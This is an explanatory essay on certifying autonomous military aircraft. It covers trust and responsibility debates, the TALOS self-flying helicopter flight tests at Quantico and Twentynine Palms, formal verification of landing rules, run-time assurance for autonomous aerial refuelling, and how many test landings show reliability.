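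Costello's example of misuse is a fatal crash in Florida on 7 May 2016. A Tesla was in Autopilot mode, which requires the driver to be ready to take over, and neither the car nor the driver braked. Autopilot had previously covered millions of miles without a casualty, and a record like that encourages people to stop watching. Costello blames the driver's excessive trust and cites a government report that found no fault with the vehicle. But the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated separately, concluded in 2017 that the car's design had contributed by allowing the driver to disengage for long periods. If so, the car's makers were partly responsible for the driver's excessive trust.

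Officials who certify machines can also trust them too much or too little. Costello draws on Hoff and Bashir's survey of 101 papers, which separates the trust people learn from experience with a system from the trust they bring to it because of their age, culture or personality. He expects certification officials near the end of their careers to have less of this prior trust in autonomy than academic researchers do. If he is right, two reviewers could read the same evidence and reach different decisions for reasons unrelated to the helicopter. A commander assessing a pilot may be biased in a similar way, for instance by favoring candidates who fly as he does. Written criteria for a machine would limit this bias, though people would still choose the criteria.

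Lyons and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is transparency, which means showing users, testers and designers the system's goals, its information about its surroundings and its limits. The second is to test the system in increasingly difficult scenarios and check its behaviour against principles coded into it. This would resemble an oral board, except that the machine would have to act rather than answer questions. Testers would still need to know how far its success in those scenarios extended to others.

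Transparency can also lead people to trust a machine too much. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) as evidence that explaining how a tool works affects how well people calibrate their trust. In that experiment, people who learned why an automated aid might make errors trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can make users more comfortable without improving their judgment, so tests of explanatory displays should measure whether people rely on the machine at the right times, not just whether they like it.

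Javorsek's briefing outlines a way to observe trust directly. A pilot commands a mission while software handles part of a dogfight, and an eye tracker in the helmet records where the pilot looks. Presumably, a pilot who keeps checking on the software does not trust it yet. This is better than asking for an opinion, but it measures only the pilot's behavior, so testers would have to compare it with how well the software flies to find out whether the trust is calibrated.

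### Predictability or values

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish two kinds of trust and argue that autonomous weapons call for the deeper one. The simpler kind rests only on predictability and reliability, and suits any tool. The deeper kind, which people normally have in one another, rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for the simpler kind in the changing conditions of war, and that the way armed forces buy weapons and train with them gives soldiers no chance to develop the deeper kind.

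A commander's trust in a pilot is of the deeper kind. When HSM-71's commander asks a pilot about a one-way mission, he has no known correct answer to compare the reply with. But the choice between the two kinds is less stark for some machines than Roff and Danks suggest. People don't need to predict which clearing a helicopter will choose if they can predict that the clearing will be level, large enough and free of obstacles. Engineers can test whether results are predictable in this way without attributing values to the software. This works when someone can say in advance what makes a result acceptable, as with much of the landing task. It doesn't help with deciding whether the delivery is worth the risk, or with telling combatants from civilians in a village, because the main difficulty in those tasks is defining a good decision.

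### Who answers for a machine's decisions?

In aviation, the pilot in command has traditionally been responsible for the safe operation of the aircraft, even if an autopilot flies nearly all of it. Some road law extends the idea. Lyons and colleagues quote a 2013 statement by the US road safety regulator that several states treated the person who activates an automated vehicle as its driver, even if that person is not in it. Such rules identify someone to blame, but that person may have had no influence over the decision that caused a crash.

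The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody who can justly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer who sent it could not control which target it chose. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. His argument concerns weapons that choose whom to kill, but much the same problem arises if an autonomous supply helicopter hits a marine while landing.

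The argument depends on the claim that people can't fairly be held responsible for what they could neither control nor foresee. That is plausible for the particular decision, but people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they couldn't foresee exactly how it would turn out. An officer who qualifies a reckless pilot is responsible for having qualified him, although the pilot is responsible for the crash. When a machine replaces the pilot, the pilot's share of the responsibility disappears. That is a loss, particularly for a victim's family who want to know who made the decision, but the officer is still responsible for having qualified the machine.

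Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further and deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They ask instead whether using the weapon distributes risk fairly among the people it may harm, and argue that some autonomous weapons could meet that test. On this view, a death caused by a weapon built and used with due care may be nobody's fault, much like a death from a rare failure of a well-built bridge. But someone must still set the acceptable level of risk and show that the weapon meets it, which is a task for certification. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armed forces may use such weapons but does not justify ruling them out altogether.

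Governments have mostly approached the problem through human control. McFarland notes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that their discussions of how to regulate these weapons almost never mention relying on trust. Cummings considers "meaningful human control" too vague to be useful. It might mean launching the weapon from thousands of miles away, or watching it until impact with the power to abort, and in either case the person may be overloaded and short of time. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

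Cummings's proposal has two layers. First, a senior person certifies that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. Cummings treats the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three journalists, as a failure at this layer, with a clear line of accountability. It happened because of faulty maps and a review that missed the error. The second layer concerns the weapon's design. Before anyone uses the weapon, its makers and the military must prove through rigorous testing that it identifies and engages targets better than a human would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but in 2019 she thought no weapon relying on machine learning to find moving targets did. She would also end US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

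Certification of this kind places responsibility on people who have time to think and can refuse to sign. It also gives manufacturers a financial reason to look for faults, which they lack if the military bears all the consequences. But it requires a comparison that is hard to make. Cummings herself says that engineers do not know how to test such systems for their possible errors. For helicopter landings, we would also need to know how often qualified pilots choose badly. And because none of NAVAIR's specialists is responsible for the choice of landing site, each of them could correctly say after a bad landing that approving that choice had not been their job.

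## What happened when a self-flying helicopter was tested as a pilot would be?

The Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) is a set of sensors and computers that lets a helicopter carry supplies to marines without a pilot flying it. Aurora Flight Sciences, a US aircraft developer, built it for the Office of Naval Research and fitted it to a UH-1 Huey. Their five-year programme ended with a demonstration on 13 December 2017, according to AIN's *Aurora Proves An Autonomous Huey Can Work; U.S. Marines Testing Next* (2017). The system's decision engine, TALOS, chose the landing place, planned the route and moved the flight controls. Costello analysed 21 of the helicopter's flights, from December 2017 to May 2018, to find out whether the Navy's existing tests could support a clearance for software that makes a pilot's decision.

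A safety pilot, who was an experimental test pilot and a qualified helicopter aircraft commander, was aboard on every flight. The FAA required this as a condition of the helicopter's experimental certificate. The FAA checked that TALOS's control inputs stayed within the aircraft's limits but, by Costello's account, had no concerns about TALOS itself, because the safety pilot was responsible for the flight. TALOS therefore flew without anyone having approved its decision-making.

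### How TALOS chose a landing place

The helicopter carried cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. TALOS used these measurements to build a height map of the ground and whatever stood on it. A route planner then searched for a path around the obstacles by trying random points, keeping those it could reach without a collision, and linking them into better and better routes. Trying more points gives a better route but takes longer to compute.

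On the approach, TALOS assessed the ground within about 50 metres of the spot the marines had asked for. Its map showed safe ground in green, objects in red, ground too close to an object in orange, and ground that was too steep or rough in blue or purple. Grey, yellow and teal marked ground where TALOS had detected no object but did not yet have enough data to rule out a large, medium or small one. The map filled in as the helicopter came nearer.

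The contract required TALOS to judge a site from about 200 feet up. It had to find a clear circle with a radius of 10 metres and no obstacles within a further 10 metres, which makes a clearing 40 metres wide, about seven times the area the rotor sweeps. (Costello gives 10 metres as the circle's diameter in one passage, but the UH-1's rotor is nearly 15 metres across and wouldn't fit.) The slope had to be less than about three degrees, half the UH-1's own limit. TALOS also had to detect an obstacle the size of an 18-inch equipment case. In practice it treated anything 11 inches high as a hazard and ruled out an ellipse of ground around it.

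TALOS estimated the wind by comparing its control inputs with the helicopter's track over the ground. It also planned an escape route before each approach, in case something moved into the landing zone. These tasks cover most of SWEEP, the checklist that Navy helicopter pilots learn, but the flights did not test elevation or engine power.

### The flights at Quantico

Costello treated the first six flights as developmental testing. They were flown between 11 December and 24 January at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. One landing zone there, according to Marine Corps Base Quantico's *Autonomous flight*, imitates an urban area on loose dirt and gravel. The test team put equipment cases in known positions to see whether TALOS would avoid them. On five flights, someone also drove a golf cart into the landing zone during an approach, and TALOS broke off and flew its escape route to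 a holding point. TALOS made 33 landings in all, and the safety pilot aborted none because TALOS broke a requirement.

Costello lists four deficiencies. Two were nuisances. The changing cargo load seemed to make the skids touch down unevenly, and landings were less consistent in gusty wind. The other two required a person to compensate. The helicopter strayed from a planned escape route because the plan did not match the way it manoeuvres, and TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable landing spot.

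The last of these could be dangerous. On the first flight, TALOS chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. The safety pilot took over and picked better ones. Costello does not count either choice as a failure, because both spots met the contract and nobody had written a requirement about bystanders.

### Two routes into the trees

On 12 December, the day before the final demonstration, the helicopter took off from a simulated base and flew towards some trees whose height TALOS had estimated incorrectly. The safety pilot took control, flew past them and switched TALOS back on. On 23 January, TALOS planned a route through trees after take-off. The pilot took over again, and Costello writes that there would otherwise have been a mishap. The helicopter then flew itself for more than half an hour.

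Aurora's engineers traced both events to a processing delay. The lidar detected the trees almost at once, but the software took seconds to add them to the height map and plan a way round them. A qualified pilot would have needed a fraction of that time. The problem was worst when the helicopter turned in the hover towards its departure heading, because the trees had been outside the lidar's field of view until then. The team made the helicopter wait longer at take-off so that the processing could finish.

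The problem did not recur, but the fix is limited. A pause helps at take-off, when the helicopter can wait, but not when an obstacle comes into view in forward flight. A fixed delay also works only if it is long enough, while a planner that treated unscanned airspace as blocked would wait as long as necessary. Most of the later flights took place in a desert where the tallest vegetation Costello describes is a shoulder-high bush, so they were not a hard test of the fix.

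Costello records both flights as passes with no aborted landings. He was assessing the choice of landing place, and the trees were on the route out. That limit was reasonable, but he also says that the six flights had "zero safety of flight issues", which is hard to reconcile with his account of the trees. He defines three grades of deficiency and puts any fault that may cause a mishap in the most serious, which test teams normally deal with before operational test. None of the four deficiencies he lists is in that grade. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, a journal paper by Costello, Jewell and Xu about the same flights, does not mention the trees.

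### The flights at Twentynine Palms

The other 15 flights took place between 29 April and 23 May 2018 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps training base in the Californian desert. Costello treated these as operational testing. The team used the first five to get to know the terrain, and the other ten supported a large exercise. Marines chose the landing zones, and nobody had cleared the brush from them. Costello asked whether the safety pilot agreed with TALOS about each site's size, slope and obstacles and about the exact landing spot, rather than checking the landings against the contract. He reports 46 autonomous landings, although his figures for the individual flights add up to 47.

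On 8 May, the helicopter completed its first full supply run to marines in the field. Aurora Flight Sciences' *AACUS Makes First Operational Cargo Delivery to US Marines* (2018) gives the load as 520 pounds of water, petrol, rations and radio equipment, with a packed cooler representing urgent cargo such as blood.

Brush caused the most trouble. On the first flight, TALOS assessed four landing zones and rejected two. The safety pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed, though it would have taken judgement and close coordination with the crew. On a later flight, marines needed water at a place with heavy foliage, and TALOS could not find a spot that met its rules. A pilot would have dismissed some of the plants as harmless, but TALOS could detect only that they were at least 11 inches high. The safety pilot switched it off and landed with the water himself.

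On 14 May, the helicopter was due to deliver supplies and refuel at a dirt runway, where the marines had laid out sandbags to mark the landing spot for the pilot, as is standard practice. TALOS classed the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took over and landed where the marines wanted. TALOS was right in a narrow sense, because a helicopter that puts one skid on a sandbag can roll over, but it had no way to recognize the sandbags as a landing signal. The other six landings that day were autonomous. Defense Daily's *Robotic Rotorcraft Brain Resupplies US Marines During Live Exercise* includes a photograph of a delivery on the same date.

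Dust was less of a problem than Aurora and the Office of Naval Research had feared. When a helicopter lands in a desert, its rotor can raise so much dust that the crew lose sight of the ground, which pilots call brownout. The concern was that the lidar would not penetrate the dust and that TALOS would break off approaches unnecessarily. TALOS had no difficulty in conditions close to brownout, and on 15 May it landed in what the safety pilot considered full brownout.

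On 13 of the 15 flights, the safety pilot agreed with TALOS on every point that Costello scored. This overstates their agreement, because the scores cover only the places TALOS accepted. The first flight has a perfect score even though TALOS rejected two landing zones. The 15 don't include the flight Costello numbers 59F125, on which the pilot had to land the water himself. Costello may have misnumbered the flight before it, on which the pilot disagreed with TALOS about size and obstacles.

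### How well the evidence supports the verdict

Costello showed the results from Twentynine Palms to senior naval officers who qualify aircraft commanders. They all agreed that TALOS, as tested, fell short of the judgement they require. Costello, working with a committee of flight-test experts, found it neither effective nor suitable for the landing task and predicted that NAVAIR would not clear it. Nobody had formally applied for a clearance.

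Aurora made the flights to demonstrate its technology and to take part in an exercise, not to answer Costello's question, and he sorted them into developmental and operational tests afterwards. The pass mark for the developmental tests, 25 landings without a safety problem, was a nominal figure he chose for the research, and even 33 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of several per cent. An operational test should also show what typical users can do. Marines on the ground used the system, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Autonomous Flight System Changes Game* reports that one operated it successfully after 15 minutes' training. But the person who made up for the system's mistakes was an experimental test pilot, not a typical fleet pilot.

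The same safety pilot flew all 21 flights, so "what a pilot would do" means what this pilot would have done. Another aircraft commander might have refused some of the sites this one would have accepted. The officers' unanimity doesn't solve this, because they all judged the same results. Jewell, who co-wrote the journal paper, is a test pilot at Aurora, but his involvement is unlikely to explain the verdict, because it went against Aurora's product.

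More seriously, no human crew flew to the same landing zones for comparison. Costello says aircraft commanders often abort a landing because the slope is not what they expected from the air. TALOS's two refusals count much less against it if ordinary crews would have turned down one of those first four zones than if they would have landed in all four.

AACUS was a demonstrator, and Costello puts it about halfway up the nine-step scale that NASA uses to rate how mature a technology is. Its contract required far more clear ground than a UH-1 needs, and its obstacle rule took no account of what the obstacle was. Many of its refusals followed directly from those rules. Costello acknowledges this but still describes the software as lacking judgement, which suggests a deeper fault than a cautious setting. Both descriptions are partly right about the brush. Engineers could raise the 11-inch threshold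 in an afternoon, but TALOS would then accept rocks as readily as bushes unless it could also recognise which was which.

Even so, the verdict on this version of TALOS is probably correct. The pilot landed with the water at a place where TALOS could not, and that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. He also had to take over on at least five flights, for various reasons. Costello's count of aborted landings is still zero for every flight because it includes only those aborted for safety or for breaking a requirement. The evidence that software in general cannot choose landing places well enough is much weaker.

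### Should a machine choose as a pilot would?

Costello and colleagues conclude that to earn a clearance, an autonomous vehicle must show that it acts much as a qualified pilot would in off-nominal conditions. The best reason for this standard is that pilots follow unwritten rules. No contract required TALOS to keep away from bystanders or treat sandbags as a signal, and those omissions came to light only when a pilot objected. Marines also plan around what helicopters normally do, so they would find it easier to work with a machine that behaved in familiar ways.

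But pilots don't all choose alike, and Costello notes that some of their choices have ended in fatal accidents. A machine may also be good at things people aren't. A crew blinded by dust has good reason to break off an approach, but lidar allowed TALOS to continue, at least on the flight of 15 May. Under a strict comparison with a cautious pilot, that landing would count as an error. The standard also fits badly with the clearance Costello proposes elsewhere in his dissertation, under which software could land anywhere that passed a fixed set of checks. TALOS did roughly that when it took the first acceptable spot, and the officers faulted it because they expect a pilot to look for the best one.

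The alternative is to ask only whether the machine is safe and useful. Officials would count how often it damages something or hurts someone, and how many of its deliveries arrive where marines can use them. Some complaints about TALOS would then disappear. For example, on 12 December the safety pilot took over to land closer to some high-ranking marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. Costello cites this as a sign of TALOS's narrow focus, but it has no bearing on whether the landing was safe or the helicopter could deliver supplies. Other complaints would remain, because landing away from the sandbags made refueling harder and refusing the brushy site would have left the marines without water.

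AACUS would still have failed, and more clearly, because the flights into the trees would count. A safety test has to cover the whole trip, not just the choice of landing place. The result would also be more useful to the designers than a finding that the software lacks judgement, because they would know that it has to tell a bush from a rock, recognise a marker and avoid flying into airspace it has not scanned.

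The weakness of this standard is that somebody has to list the harms and benefits beforehand. The spot close to people on the ground would have passed, just as it passed the contract, unless somebody had thought of bystanders. So it seems best to use the pilot's choices to look for gaps in the specification, not as the pass mark. When the pilot disagrees with the machine, the test team can ask whether the pilot knew something the specification leaves out. If so, they can add it, and if it was only a preference, they can ignore it. Several pilots would be better than one, since each would notice different things.

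A wide safety margin makes a bad landing less likely, but it also means more refusals, and every refusal leaves marines without supplies or sends a crew to deliver them by a route that may be more dangerous. The Marine Corps has to decide how many refusals it can tolerate, and at the time of the demonstration it had not settled what it wanted from AACUS. Aurora Flight Sciences' *Autonomous UH-1H successfully demonstrates flight and operational capabilities* (2017) quotes Lieutenant General Robert Walsh, who headed the Corps' combat development command, as saying that the capability had come "ahead of requirements" and that it was up to the marines to work out how to use it.

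AIN reported that the Marine Corps planned two years of trials at Twentynine Palms, starting in spring 2018. Costello's flight records cover only about the first month. In 2020, he still described AACUS as a technology demonstration not intended for service, though he thought the results were promising. Costello and his colleagues recommend better sensors and enough training images for the software to learn that a thin bush may be acceptable while a small rock is not.

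## Can a pilot's judgement be written down and proved?

TALOS followed rules from a contract that left out things any pilot would consider. In a separate part of his dissertation, Costello turned the checklist that Navy pilots use into exact rules for an autonomous helicopter and used a computer to check their logic. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) presents the same work as a journal article.

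### From a checklist to limits

Each item in SWEEP guards against a particular kind of accident. On too steep a slope, the first skid or wheel to touch becomes a pivot that the helicopter can roll over. Wind matters more to a helicopter than to an aeroplane because a helicopter lands with little forward speed, and the wind near the ground can shift in ways that are hard to foresee from 200 feet. Engines lose performance as elevation increases. Crews abandon some low-priority missions if the site has no escape route. Power is the margin between what the engines can deliver that day and what the helicopter needs to hover.

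Costello wrote these items as eight yes-or-no assessments, with limits for the H-60, a family of helicopters that the Navy flies.

| Assessment | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | Up to 5 degrees fore and aft, 2 degrees side to side |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 knots |
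| Power | A 10% margin throughout the approach and landing |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet above sea level |
| Way in | A valid route from the start point to a hover over the site |
| Escape route | A valid route back to the start point from the way in |

Most of these compare a measurement with a limit or check whether a route exists. The obstruction assessment instead requires deciding what would hinder a safe landing. That was the hard part for a pilot looking at bushes from 200 feet, and the table doesn't make it easier.

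The software may land anywhere that passes all eight. Costello's example is an empty football field at sea level in calm wind, where every spot between the 15-yard lines is clear of the goalposts and nobody can predict which one the software will choose. Read literally, his wind limit rules out this field because it requires at least 2 knots of headwind. The error hardly matters in an illustration, but his proof could not have revealed it.

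### The order of decisions

The rules also need an order, so Costello used a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. His has seven states. In the reset state, the software compares the fuel on board with "bingo" fuel, the amount needed to reach a safe landing field. If there is too little, the helicopter returns to base. Otherwise, the software picks a site and runs the SWEEP checks.

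If the site passes, the software plans a route to a hover above it. The helicopter flies the route and then descends, while the software repeats the checks until touchdown. If the site fails or no route exists, the software returns to reset and tries another site. If a check fails during the approach or descent, the helicopter flies the escape route to the start point before the software resets and tries another site.

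Costello examined these rules for consistency and completeness. Rules are consistent if no case has more than one outcome, and complete if every case has some outcome. A cut-down version with two conditions shows how the test works:

| Fuel above bingo? | Site passes SWEEP? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Return to base |
| No | Yes | Return to base |
| Yes | No | Reset and try another site |
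| Yes | Yes | Plan a route |

This table is complete because all four combinations appear, and consistent because each has only one next step. Without the third row, the helicopter would have no instruction after finding a bad site. If the last row were "plan a route whenever the site passes", a helicopter low on fuel above a good site would have two conflicting instructions.

Costello's full table has more conditions and also allows the entries "unknown" and "not applicable". He argues that the table is consistent because no two of its columns are the same. This doesn't guarantee consistency, since two different columns can both fit one case if some of their entries are "not applicable". His procedure makes the checks in a fixed order, which probably prevents a conflict.

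### What the theorem prover proved

Costello then entered the rules in PVS, a theorem prover. This is a program that checks each step of a logical proof and makes sure that the proof covers every case. He used ten basic propositions, such as "the slope of the landing zone is adequate", grouped under three broader ones. In English, three of the resulting statements are:

- The landing zone is suitable if its size and slope are adequate and it is clear of obstructions.
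- The landing zone is not valid if its elevation or its winds are out of limits.
- The helicopter can complete the landing under suitable conditions if SWEEP stays valid from the start point to the hover and from the hover to the ground.

In logical notation, the first is *Size* ∧ *Slope* ∧ *Clear* ⇒ *Suitable*, where ∧ means "and". Costello tested the model on 11 imaginary landing zones, one that satisfied all ten propositions and ten that each failed one. The model accepted only the zone that satisfied them all. He also listed all 256 (2⁸) possible combinations of results from the eight pass-or-fail assessments. Only a pass on all eight allows a landing. He concedes that the list "may seem a trivial contribution" but says that NAVAIR's experts would use it as evidence when accepting risk.

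The proof is close to trivial mathematically. A rule that accepts a site only if every answer is yes will reject any site with a no, and the proof would work equally well if "clear of obstructions" were replaced by an irrelevant criterion. It does establish that no combination of answers lets through a site that fails any criterion. That would be more useful in a program with hundreds of interacting rules, where people easily miss a gap.

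But the answers are assumptions. Costello assumes that the sensors give an adequate picture of the surroundings, that somebody has programmed the right limits, and that the software can tell which obstructions are a threat. These assumptions don't show that the ground below is clear. He also writes that the analysis is "not a formal verification of the software", because it concerns a specification and nobody proved that any program obeys it. Costello and Xu acknowledge that the assumptions contain judgement calls a qualified pilot would have to make.

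Costello showed the rules to four naval commanders with authority to qualify helicopter aircraft commanders. All four agreed that the assessments would be enough to qualify a decision engine for the landing task, provided that the assumptions were valid. That is a major condition, because one of the assumptions is that the system can tell a harmless plant from a dangerous one, which TALOS could not do.

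### Certifying what a system will not do

The proof is more useful as part of a different approach to certification. In *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, Costello and Xu (2023) write that NAVAIR's current processes require testing a system in all possible conditions to find out what it will do. An autonomous system faces too many conditions for that, so Costello and Xu propose certifying what it will not do. On the football field, officials would need evidence that the helicopter never lands where an assessment fails, rather than a prediction of where it will land.

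This makes unpredictable behaviour much easier to accept, but a helicopter that never lands also satisfies every prohibition. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated air traffic control system that prevents all conflicts by grounding all aircraft. The paper proposes specifying how busy the system must be, for example by limiting how long a flight may wait for permission to take off. For a supply helicopter, the equivalent might be a minimum share of deliveries completed at sites where a qualified crew would have landed.

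Someone also has to think of everything the system must not do. Fisher and colleagues point out that things a human operator would obviously never do tend to go unwritten. When software replaces a trained pilot, the authorities have to write them down.

### Three kinds of formal method

The field of formal methods includes proofs about specifications and software. In theorem proving, people state a claim in logic and build a proof that a computer checks. One proof can cover every possible wind speed, but people usually have to do much of the work. In 2009, researchers finished proving that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, matches its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. The requirement to be proved also has to be exact. Costello and Xu note that most formal work on autonomous aircraft concerns tasks such as collision avoidance, where the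 rules give a distance to keep and leave little to the pilot's judgement.

Model checking is more automatic. A model checker explores every sequence of events that a description allows, and outputs any that break a stated requirement. Suppose the requirement is that a helicopter following Costello's state machine always has the 5 units of fuel it needs to return to base. It has 6 units at reset, so it is allowed to look for a landing site. The approach uses 1 unit, a check fails just before touchdown, and the escape route uses another unit. The helicopter is back at reset with 4 units, so the fuel check sends it back to base, which it can't reach.

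Costello's rules permit this because they compare the fuel with bingo only at reset. Designers could fix it by adding the fuel used in a failed approach to the bingo figure. The test for consistency and completeness would not find the problem, because the rules permit exactly one action at every step.

Model checking is difficult because a system can have so many possible states. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions have over a billion combinations, and a quantity such as wind speed has no natural limit on its possible values. Engineers therefore simplify the model, and then have to show that it still resembles the aircraft. Webster, Cameron and colleagues combine model checking with simulation in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

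Neural networks need other techniques because they contain no readable rules, only numbers that training has adjusted. Engineers can still calculate limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Imagine a tiny network that takes the measured height of an object, *x* inches, and calculates

*a* = max(0, *x* − 6), *b* = max(0, *x* − 9), danger = 2*a* − *b*.

The software rejects a site if the danger score is 6 or more. The lidar reads 11 inches but could be wrong by an inch either way, so *x* lies between 10 and 12. Then *a* lies between 4 and 6, and *b* between 1 and 3. This guarantees only a score of at least 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, which is too low to prove that the software rejects the site. If the engineers split the range in half, the same calculation guarantees a score of at least 6 for heights from 10 to 11, and at least 7 for heights from 11 to 12. This proves that the software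 rejects the site for every height in the range, which no finite number of tests could do.

Real networks have many more inputs, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. The early standard examples were networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons. By 2025, tools could prove some properties of image classifiers with over 100 million adjustable numbers, though usually only for small changes to particular pictures.

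Besides size, another difficulty is specifying which inputs a proof must cover. An engineer can specify that no pixel changes by more than 1%, but nobody can write "every bush that could tip a helicopter over" as a range of pixel values. The small proof above has the same limitation, because it covers every reading from 10 to 12 inches but not a bush whose thin top branches the lidar missed.

### Which method suits which part?

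Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles immediate control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit instructions, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer, which they illustrate with airmanship, handles situations where no rule applies or where it may be right to break one. For a supply helicopter, holding a steady hover would belong to the reactions layer and applying SWEEP to the rules layer. Deciding whether marines need water badly enough to justify a worse site would belong to the principles layer.

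One proposal is to identify what a human licence tests and work out how to assess the same quality in software. Assessing physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land, requires simulation and tests of component skills. Assessors can check knowledge of procedures and regulations with realistic scenarios or formal proof. A written examination would not work, because software can store all the answers without being able to apply them. Assessors also need to test separately for qualities that are taken for granted when licensing people, such as common sense and self-preservation.

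Even part of the principles layer may be provable. In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and can either come down in a populated area or cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated one. It should cross the boundary, and its operator should tell air traffic control. If the priorities are written explicitly in the software, engineers can prove that it ranks people's safety above the boundary. If they exist only implicitly in a trained network, assessors have to rely on testing it in scenarios. This is a good reason to keep such decisions in a separate, readable part of the program, even if a network handles perception.

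### Refuelling in the air

In June 2021, officials from the US Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and the FAA met engineers and academics for a two-day online summit on certifying autonomous functions. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Aurora, the builder of TALOS, took part. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) reports that the participants worked through a single example, an unmanned aircraft taking fuel from a tanker.

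In the Navy's method, the tanker trails a hose ending in a basket, called a drogue. The receiving pilot has to put a probe into the coupler at the drogue's centre with less than 4 inches of error, while turbulence and the bow wave of the pilot's own aircraft push the basket about. NASA and the Pentagon's research agency demonstrated autonomous refuelling by this method in 2006, and the X-47 team did so in 2015, but both had only temporary clearances, with many precautions and a person supervising. The aim of the summit was to find a route to a permanent clearance.

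In the agreed plan, satellite navigation brings the aircraft to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. A camera and neural network then locate the drogue, and the aircraft closes in. It must stay out of a zone around the tanker and inside a "corridor of autonomy", a volume of air around the drogue's expected position. A conventional monitor enforces both limits. If the probe is about to leave the corridor, the aircraft drops back to the starting point (Costello and Xu, 2023).

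Refuelling suits this approach better than landing does. Engineers can define the forbidden space in feet from the tanker, and the aircraft nearly always has somewhere safe to go. The network can misjudge the drogue's position without causing a collision with the tanker, as long as the navigation and the monitor work. But the aircraft could still miss the coupler repeatedly, and an aircraft that can't refuel over the ocean may be lost.

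No flight-test results support the plan yet. Costello and Xu list emergencies, hardware faults, sensor limits and cyber intrusion among the matters still to be evaluated. Costello and Adams recommend that a later summit include NAVAIR's own subject experts, who would need to approve a clearance.

Costello's later work with colleagues has concentrated on the network, which is sensible because the corridor doesn't prove that the network recognises the drogue. University of Maryland's *Advancing Autonomous Systems Education and Research* shows a network trained on flights behind a KC-130 tanker correctly finding the drogue behind an F/A-18, a much smaller aircraft. That is encouraging, but one picture doesn't show how often the network succeeds. A 2024 paper, listed in University of Maryland's *Faculty Directory*, sets out a development process for such networks, and a 2025 paper, listed in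 University of Maryland's *Donald Bucket Costello III*, covers ways to find the drogue in an image.

### When the rules run out

An experienced commander might object that pilots follow SWEEP on ordinary days, but the commanding officer trusts them to handle the days when the rules don't cover the situation or would lead to a bad decision. If judgement is whatever a pilot needs at that point, nobody can write it down in advance.

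One reply is that a machine doesn't need this kind of judgement if it can refuse the site, go back to the start point and leave the decision to a person. A human aircraft commander often has to act because nobody else can, but the Navy can send an autonomous helicopter only on missions where a refusal is tolerable. The reply seems right for many supply flights, and for refuelling near a base where the aircraft could land instead. It is much less convincing for a helicopter carrying a casualty, or one that has already descended between buildings with little power to spare.

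The reply also assumes that the machine can detect when its rules don't cover a situation. Sometimes it can, because a limit is exceeded or no landing site meets the requirements. But on TALOS's first test flight, the landing spot was too close to people on the ground and still met every written requirement, so nothing in the rules would have made the software stop.

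## How much testing would show that a machine is reliable enough?

A proof covers only the failures that somebody thought to rule out. Testing can reveal others, because a helicopter that rolls over on landing has failed whether or not anyone anticipated the cause. But testers see only a sample of the landings a machine will make, so they need to know how much evidence of reliability a run of good landings provides.

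### What a clean record shows

Suppose a machine fails each trial with the same probability *p*, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p*, testers find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

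This is the bound at 95% confidence. Beyond a few dozen trials it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any machine worse than the bound would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. The probability that this machine is better than the bound also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

TALOS made 33 landings at Quantico that Costello counted as clean. For that record, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 8.7%, so it is compatible with about one bad landing in twelve. His nominal pass mark was 25 landings, which would have given a bound of 11.3% if all were clean. To show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at the same confidence, a machine needs about 3,000 landings if none fail, or about 4,700 if one fails.

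Even these figures overstate the evidence for the machine's reliability. TALOS made its 33 landings on six flights at one base, so many of them shared the same ground and weather and were not fully independent. The bound also applies only to what the testers scored, and they did not score the two routes into the trees.

Comparing a machine with human crews takes even more trials, because the crews' failure rate is uncertain too. If crews chose badly on 2% of landings and the machine on 1%, the Navy would need roughly 1,800 landings by each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence.

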